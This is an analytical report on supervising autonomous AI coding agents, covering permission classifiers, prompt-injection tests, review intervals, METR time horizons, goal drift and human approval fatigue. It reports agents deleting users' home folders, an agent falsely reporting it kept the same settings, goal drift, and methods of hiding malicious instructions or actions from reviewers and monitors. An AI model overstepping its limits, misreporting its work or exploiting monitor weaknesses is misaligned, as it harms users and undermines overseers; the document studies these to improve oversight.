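| Runs in a hard monitoring test with at least one action denied | 96.1% |

The 99.3% covers attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI says most of the additional missed actions were not serious enough to deny. The 90.3% for overreach can't be compared directly with the 83% that auto mode caught, because OpenAI's cases were artificial and Anthropic's were real.

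One outside test used the same attacks on both products. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read and made 720 attempts on each model. According to Anthropic, none succeeded against its three models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks turned off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The result is more informative about Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access. Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about 70% of those. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

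OpenAI says Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Its testers found cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have refused. OpenAI also does not offer Auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which would need other kinds of monitoring.

Like the gate in the earlier example, a sandbox does nothing about ordinary errors that spread through later work, so users of either product still need check-ins.

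### A review after 10 calls or 5 minutes

The review system that Sun and colleagues added to Codex is aimed at such errors. Before the agent carries out a plan, the system checks whether the plan leaves an important choice open. If a tool fails or the agent significantly changes its approach, the system reviews what changed. It reviews the results after the agent carries out a plan, and also after the 10 tool calls or 5 minutes mentioned earlier.

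At four actions a minute, the rate in the earlier examples, the agent reaches 10 calls in two and a half minutes. The time limit comes first only when calls average more than 30 seconds, as with a slow test suite. Sun and colleagues chose these numbers as part of the design and did not compare them with others.

One trial offers a good example in favour of triggering a review when something fails. An agent was comparing two search methods when part of its software crashed, and it switched to a backup that, unknown to the user, handled random numbers differently. Without the review system, the agent reported that it had used the same settings. When the review system was in place, the agent noticed the change, corrected the code and ran the comparison again. A review set for a fixed number of actions could easily have come before the crash or long after it.

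The main experiments tested whether eight AI models could find decisions that a user should check, such as deleting saved data, and the evidence for those decisions. The models worked from either the original record or a version that grouped related evidence. On 100 real coding sessions, all eight models found at least one key piece of evidence more often with the grouped version, but even the best did so in only 61% of sessions.

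Longer sessions were harder. For three of the models working from the original record, that share averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third. The sessions differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that the chance of catching an error, q in the earlier formula, may fall as the interval grows because there is more to read. That would be a reason to review somewhat more often than the formula implies.

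More frequent reviews also mean more false alarms. In a separate test with 50 sessions that needed the user's attention and 50 that didn't, one model given the grouped evidence flagged 94% of the first group but also 84% of the second. Another flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. Better evidence alone won't fix this, because the model already had the relevant evidence in every failure Sun and colleagues examined in the real sessions.

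### Runs with nobody to ask

Agents increasingly run from scripts or overnight, when an approval prompt would go unanswered for hours. Anthropic originally ended such a run when the number of blocked actions in auto mode reached either limit. Now, according to Anthropic, the agent keeps working without carrying out the blocked action. A few false alarms no longer end a long job, but the owner may not learn of a serious block until the job finishes.

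Claude Code has a stricter mode for scripts with predictable needs, such as one that runs the same tests every night. The mode allows only actions approved in advance and refuses everything else without waiting for approval. It is less useful for open-ended tasks, because the owner can't list the right actions beforehand.

The caps on turns and dollars in Anthropic's Agent SDK are the simplest protection here, but they stop good runs as well as bad ones, and reaching a cap doesn't mean anyone has reviewed the work. If the developer's program automatically resumes every run that hits a cap, the cap only pauses the run, much as timed halts pause trading in stock markets. Sessions started through the SDK begin in Manual mode, so the developer has to decide who or what will answer the permission requests.

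### How people supervised Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. The 45-second median mentioned earlier is for a turn, which lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. At four actions a minute, that is three actions. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, or about 180 actions at the same rate. It rose steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and the product mattered as well as the model. It fell somewhat after mid-January.

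Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

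That reading is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, and a turn with more actions gives users more chances to interrupt, so a higher rate doesn't prove that they watch each action more closely.

On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in about 35% of its stops and asked for approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic doesn't know whether it asked at the right moments.

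The study also covered nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents. The earlier figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions comes from this sample. About 73% of the calls also seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these judgements from the context of single calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic couldn't follow whole runs, see any later review by the customer, or distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and undo.

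The figures for Claude Code are already out of date. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

### Which actions should require a person

Anthropic concluded from the February study that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommended asking instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Later evidence supports the conclusion against requiring approval for every action. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off, so many prompts can lead to fewer checks than a few would. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a dangerous command when a permission prompt for it appeared.

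But being able to intervene doesn't help with a payment or any other action that does all its harm at once. Shi and DiFranzo agree that constant approval wears people out, but would instead concentrate human attention just before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, where the agent is very uncertain, and where the action affects someone other than the user. The last case is the best argument for making approval compulsory. A user who skips a check saves their own time, but if the agent cancels another passenger's booking, that passenger bears the loss.

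Reviewing the finished work can't replace these gates either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A developer could read every changed line and not learn that the agent had deleted a database.

Some companies that use auto mode have added their own approval steps. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at Nuro who still checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto who reviews each call that touches production systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they may not be typical, but all three still have a person review the same kind of action.

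According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a user can add a rule that requires a person's approval every time before a particular command runs, and the classifier can't give that approval instead. A stricter rule forbids the command altogether, and administrators can set rules for a whole organisation. Telling the agent "don't push until I review" is weaker, because the software may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation.

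A classifier makes a human gate worthwhile for fewer actions. In the earlier example, a gate paid for itself when more than $4,000 was at stake. If the classifier has already stopped 83% of the wrong actions, that threshold rises to about $23,500. This assumes the user still catches half of the wrong actions that remain, as in that example. They may well catch more, since the classifier mostly fails by misjudging what the user agreed to, and the user knows what they meant. But a tired user may catch far fewer.

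People also seem to respond differently to different kinds of approval request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of permission prompts. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users spot a danger. It does show that people will say no when a request is worth thinking about, which is a reason to have few compulsory approval gates and make their prompts specific.

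Removing approval gates can lead to data loss. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux as saying that this happened most often when Codex had full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review, and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake. This is OpenAI's own explanation, and it doesn't show how many deletions a reviewer would have stopped. But deleting a home folder is easy to recognise in advance, and requiring approval for it would almost never interrupt legitimate work.

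The hardest part of a legal requirement would be defining the actions it covers. Anthropic has revised its own list many times in 2026. For example, auto mode used to block the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch but now usually allows it. A law that listed commands would soon be out of date, as Tarbert feared would happen with rules for automated trading. A law that named effects, such as paying money, permanently deleting other people's data or contacting someone outside the organisation, would last longer, but somebody would still have to judge which commands have those effects.

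## How many steps an agent can take before it goes wrong

If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that n steps in a row all succeed is sⁿ. That chance falls to one half after ln 2/(−ln s) steps, which is about 693 steps at 99.9% reliability per step and about 6,900 at 99.99%. An agent that takes 240 steps an hour would reach 693 in just under three hours.

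| Reliability per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no error | Steps with an 80% chance | Steps with a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The earlier example of a check-in every 316 actions also assumed one error per thousand actions. At that rate, about 27% of the intervals would contain at least one error.

These figures are too pessimistic for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. A coding agent that makes a bad edit often finds out the next time it runs the tests. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, one error per thousand steps becomes one lasting error per ten thousand, and the 50% point moves from 693 steps to about 6,900. Repair doesn't help with a mistaken payment or a sent email, which the agent can't take back.

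The figures are too optimistic when one mistake makes others more likely. Suppose the error rate rises from 0.1% to 1% after the first mistake. The chance of a flawless run stays the same, but the expected number of errors in 1,000 steps rises from 1 to about 4.3.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) reports this effect in models that are now old. Each model got a list of words with a number for each word and, turn after turn, had to look up some of the words and add their numbers to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so it tested only whether the model could keep carrying out simple instructions. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. This happened in larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem. Most current agents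 reason, so the effect may be weaker in them.

### What a 27-hour horizon measures

METR's time horizon series is the best-known evidence on how long a task agents can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can now complete, at a 50% success rate, tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. This length was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

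A time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs or how many actions it takes. The calculation uses only how long each task takes a human and whether each run succeeded, so an agent that finishes in 200 actions gets the same score as one that needs 2,000.

An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon if the job consists of many short tasks. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, an agent that processes 10,000 invoices might take 50,000 actions without facing a long task. The relevant measure is then the error rate per invoice. At 99.9% reliability, about ten invoices would be wrong.

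The horizons are uncertain, especially for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason, shown in a research note by METR (2026), is that the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better results made the curve steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut the estimate to about 7 hours.

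ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Doubling the length of a task therefore doesn't always add the same amount of risk.

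### Horizons at higher success rates

Few owners would leave an agent alone with a job that it fails half the time. METR estimates the horizon at any success rate s from a fitted curve:

horizon at s = h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

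A constant failure rate would give a much smaller drop. The table compares the two for a model with a 12-hour horizon, with β set so that the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Horizon if the failure rate is constant | Horizon on METR's kind of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 21 seconds |

The bottom row is unreliable because its two answers differ by a factor of 30. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even at 80%, METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double the estimated horizon of a recent model.

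Success rates also seem to be lower on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, Naam gives an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

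The size of this gap is doubtful, because one side of the comparison is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability and because companies may give their agents some tasks that nobody could complete. But its direction is plausible, since METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. An owner who set an oversight interval from the published horizons could easily make it too long.

### Whether agents have a half-life

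Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule that would have made horizons easier to use. If an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would complete half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Ord found that the rule fitted METR's early data. A natural explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the task.

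Newer data fit the rule less well. Analysts have tried a more general curve,

success rate = exp(−(t/a)^κ)

where t is the length of the task and a sets the scale. The half-life rule is the case κ = 1. If κ is below 1, longer tasks add less risk per minute. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites fits by Hamilton that put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for people. Zhao also quotes Ord's revised view that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". Ord now thinks the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

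The curve doesn't show that the failure rate falls during a task, which would let an owner check an agent closely at the start and leave it alone later. It compares different tasks and doesn't follow any single task from beginning to end. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have one of 16 hours. The average success rate on one-hour tasks is 73%, which is 27% below a perfect score. The average on nine-hour tasks is only about 4.5% lower than on eight-hour tasks, because the agent already fails nearly all the eight-hour tasks with the shorter half-life. The failure rate seems to decline as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that a κ below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises as the agent works.

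Tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how reliably an agent completes them. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of the same model on the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with success depending only on the model and the human time, the figure would have been about 60%. The kind of task can therefore matter more than the number of steps, and an owner may learn a lot by running one typical job several times.

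Repeated runs also give some evidence that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. If the rate were constant, four runs of a one-hour task would carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes in a row would be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, cited by Zhao, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which means that a task about 2.3 times as long carried four times the risk.

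This suggests the opposite of Ord's revised view, but it depends on its own assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it multiplied the last result by one coefficient and added another. Each step was a calculation within a single response, not a tool call. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference on those 24 steps had to come from the task being longer.

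In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 arithmetic problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. If the errors had been spread evenly, the error rates would be about 0.6% and 1.4% per step. The model would have an even chance of completing about 120 steps without an error at the first rate, and about 50 at the second.

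The effect appeared in three more experiments with new problems. It was largest in a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

The failure rate also rose within the long tasks. In the first experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been as reliable as the first. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap was 13.2 points. Zhao's measurements therefore support a rising failure rate for this task without relying on the doubtful assumption.

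In one experiment, Qwen3-8B's success on the first 24 steps fell by 9.5 points, mostly because the lists in the prompt were longer. The longer lists lowered success by 11.5 points and asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3, while an extra sentence in the instructions raised it by 3.3. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop.

Both models are far weaker than the leading ones, and arithmetic has little in common with most agents' work. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate an agent's reliability on long jobs by extrapolating from short ones. It also suggests that an owner could make some long jobs more reliable by dividing them into separate tasks, each with only the information it needs.

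### A million steps by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) takes this idea to an extreme with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone at 99.9% reliability per move would make about 1,049 mistakes, so it would have almost no chance of finishing without one.

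The researchers gave each move to a fresh call to the model, with only the information needed for that move. They repeated the call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake, using a small model that is now out of date.

The arithmetic of voting explains how this is possible. Suppose a single vote is right with probability s, and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the wrong move wins is

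1/(1 + (s/(1 − s))ᵏ)

With s = 0.999 and a lead of three, the chance of a mistake on any one move is about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Each move takes just over three calls on average. With s = 0.99 and the same lead, the expected number of mistakes in the puzzle is about one.

Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent. If every run misunderstands the task in the same way, the votes will agree on a wrong answer. This seriously limits voting in ordinary work, where runs on the same task often succeed or fail together. The Tower of Hanoi also has a known procedure with one correct next move, while there may be many acceptable ways to fix a bug or answer a customer. An owner could still use votes on proposed actions, but only before the agent carries them out.

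### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can carry out each step competently and still end up working towards something the user did not ask for. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing goals over long simulated runs. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some degree.

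Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so 100,000 tokens is not a useful limit for a current agent. The experiment is more helpful for deciding what to review. Drift can accumulate, so a reviewer who reads only the work since the last check-in could miss it. Comparing the work with the original request would be more likely to reveal it.

### Whether a supervisor can tell when to intervene

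A supervisor can't tell from an average error rate whether to stop the action it is reviewing. *ReplayRCA* tests this decision in a simulated online retailer, where agents refund late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy or a memo with a dull title that changes the promised delivery dates. The failed runs averaged 66 steps. Across all runs, the AI supervisor had an average of 17 gates at which it could step in.

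To score an intervention, the software restores the exact state before the action, replaces the action and lets the same agent finish the job five times. It then subtracts the success rate of five more runs in which the agent's original action went ahead. The score therefore excludes any recovery the agent would have made alone.

Each of five supervisors saw 62 runs that were going to fail and 25 that were going to succeed.

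| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain in success on failing runs | Succeeding runs in which it intervened | Tokens written per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 1,766 |
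| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 1,008 |

All five supervisors were good at recognising that a run was in trouble but much worse at saving it, since even the best raised the success rate by less than half. The two best wrote the most before each decision, and one is a small open model, so careful supervision may not require the most powerful system.

Timing seems to be part of the difficulty. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw the whole failed run and could choose the step to change, but by only 30.6 when it watched the same runs live. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as decisive. It also tended to make the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The agent then had to make the important decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

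One failed run shows how much a single step can matter. The agent had issued a series of refunds and was about to email the customer. Most of the models that diagnosed the run replaced the email, and with each replacement the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the last refund, and the agent failed all five attempts. It had succeeded in three of five with the original refund.

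The decisive step can come after the step where the error began. An agent might skip reading the policy at step 5 and issue the wrong refund at step 40. A supervisor could prevent the wrong refund by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by correcting the amount at step 40. This supports placing gates before irreversible actions, because a gate at step 40 can catch a mistake made at step 5.

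Two features of the test probably make supervision look easier than it is. About 71% of the runs were heading for failure, far more than most owners would tolerate. If only 5% were heading for failure, a supervisor with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's record would intervene correctly in about 50 of 1,000 runs and unnecessarily in about 114. The 114 is uncertain because the test had only 25 successful runs, so the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The false alarms also did almost no damage in the simulation, but in a real company each could take up a person's time.

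The failures were also repeatable, because the researchers kept only those where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when replayed. When they looked for such failures in Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent that passed 92% of its tasks at the first attempt, 210 attempts produced only three, and even those succeeded in 60% to 80% of replays. Better agents may fail less often but also less predictably, and *ReplayRCA* doesn't show whether a supervisor could catch those failures.

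### Failed tasks and harmful actions

The step counts in these experiments range from about 50 sums for a small model to more than a million puzzle moves made with voting. An owner can't assume that any of these counts holds for a different agent or job, but they can suggest a starting estimate for errors that spread through later work. The owner can then replace that estimate with a measurement on typical tasks.

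METR's tests are much less useful for the payments, leaks and deletions that do all their harm at once, because they record whether the agent completed the task. An agent could pass after exposing a password, or fail without harming anybody. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't show that harmful actions are becoming rarer at the same pace.

The tests are also too small to reliably detect rare failures. If an agent deletes a customer's data once in 10,000 runs, the 1,000 or so runs of a METR evaluation have a 90% chance of including no deletions. A company that starts 10,000 runs a day should expect about one deletion every day.

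## How many reviews a person can do well

The formulas for the best interval treat q, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, as fixed. A human reviewer's q seems to fall as reviews accumulate, so a schedule with more reviews can catch fewer errors. Part of the reason is that nearly every request is harmless. If one action in a thousand is wrong and someone answers 100 approval prompts a day, a wrong action comes up about once in ten days. The rest of the time, approving without reading is quicker and gives the same result as reading carefully. Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the resulting decline in attention.

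Psychologists described similar effects long before AI agents existed. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of habituation in code review, cites the vigilance decrement, a drop in performance when people monitor something for a long time, and the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms make people respond less to real ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research on security warnings, which found that few people notice or understand the permission screens they see when installing an app, and that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look familiar.

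### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured q for approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

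Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The classifier that makes these decisions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

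Having a person check the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. People working on their own projects know what they asked for, so they might catch more of the commands the classifier missed than these testers did.

The testers worked in a test environment and had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live database. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who click through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic sells the classifier, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which matters because a reviewer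 who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command.

Willison (2026), an outside commentator, accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands.

A gate is much less useful when q, the catch rate, is low. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught half of the wrong actions, and a $2 gate was worthwhile when more than $4,000 was at stake. With a catch rate of 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $14,700, and with 5% it rises to $40,000.

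### What the prompt shows

People can do considerably better than 13.6%. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

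| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

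Even with the shortest prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests. They knew that reviewing was their job, they had only 12 requests to review, and half of those were unsafe. Any of these facts, or the difference in tasks, could explain why they did better than Anthropic's testers.

Most of the improvement in the experiment came from showing people more information. The benefit of organising the same facts around the consequence is less certain, because the estimated difference between the last two rows is compatible with no effect. Both fuller prompts took about twice as long as the shortest and made the work feel more demanding, so a reviewer can answer fewer in a day.

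Ordinary approval prompts often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files.

### Changes over months

Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't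 becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation because comments declined as approvals rose. But better code also needs fewer comments, and they did not measure code quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* found some change in reviewers' behaviour but not the decline in the language of their reviews that habituation might cause.

### Whether fewer, larger reviews work better

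Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, which might mean that people review well when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, and users may ask for plans mainly when they already think a job needs care.

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, recorded what 16 developers asked for when they reviewed plans. The developers made 54 requests while using the existing plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Of these, 12 were about the plan's presentation, 11 asked for clarification, and only 7 corrected or added a software requirement. If Claude Code's users behave similarly, many of the rejected plans needed revision but weren't dangerous.

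Plans can also produce approval fatigue. Six of ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or passing them through. One had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Engineers using HULA, another coding agent that shows its plans, approved 82% of them.

Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Agents carrying out plans from the existing plan modes failed to follow 7 of the 18 commitments that the developers had added. Yet *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers often treat the plan as a faithful account of the work and check it instead of the code. A plan review therefore needs to be followed by a check-in on the finished work.

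Showing people fewer prompts doesn't reliably improve their answers either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond its task.

| How permission worked | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
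| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Most of the rules people set in advance were "ask", which postponed the decision, and people then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Some of this group was not recruited at random. Eighteen prompts are also too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an owner cut 500 prompts to 50.

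A better-supported approach is to give the reviewer something specific to check. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other kinds of sensitive action without a close look. Careful code review in general had no clear effect. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others.

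In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a check to fail, but they often missed mistakes that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. A review that starts when something fails therefore gives the reviewer a useful cue, but errors that don't cause a failure need a reviewer who knows what to look for.

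### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention runs down. The chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓth review is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

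Turan applied this to 125 possible actions by a coding agent. Software scores each action for risk, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to the reviewer. The threshold must be low enough that dangerous actions reach the reviewer, but high enough that the reviewer isn't already tired when they arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the software sends everything |
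|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A smaller example shows why the benefit rises and then falls. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 gets 50 prompts, with 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. The reviewer catches 8.7 of the 10 on average. If the software mixes in 75 more prompts, all harmless, the reviewer catches only about 4.8, because many of the dangerous actions now arrive later. With the extra prompts, the reviewer would catch more dangerous actions than before only if at least 8 of the 75 were dangerous.

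The result therefore depends on the software having some ability to rank risks. If the extra actions were as likely to be dangerous as the first 50, more reviews would always catch more in this model, although each added review would catch less than the one before.

An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, hiding the attack among 50 harmless actions gave it a 40% chance of success. When the software sent 26%, the chance was still zero.

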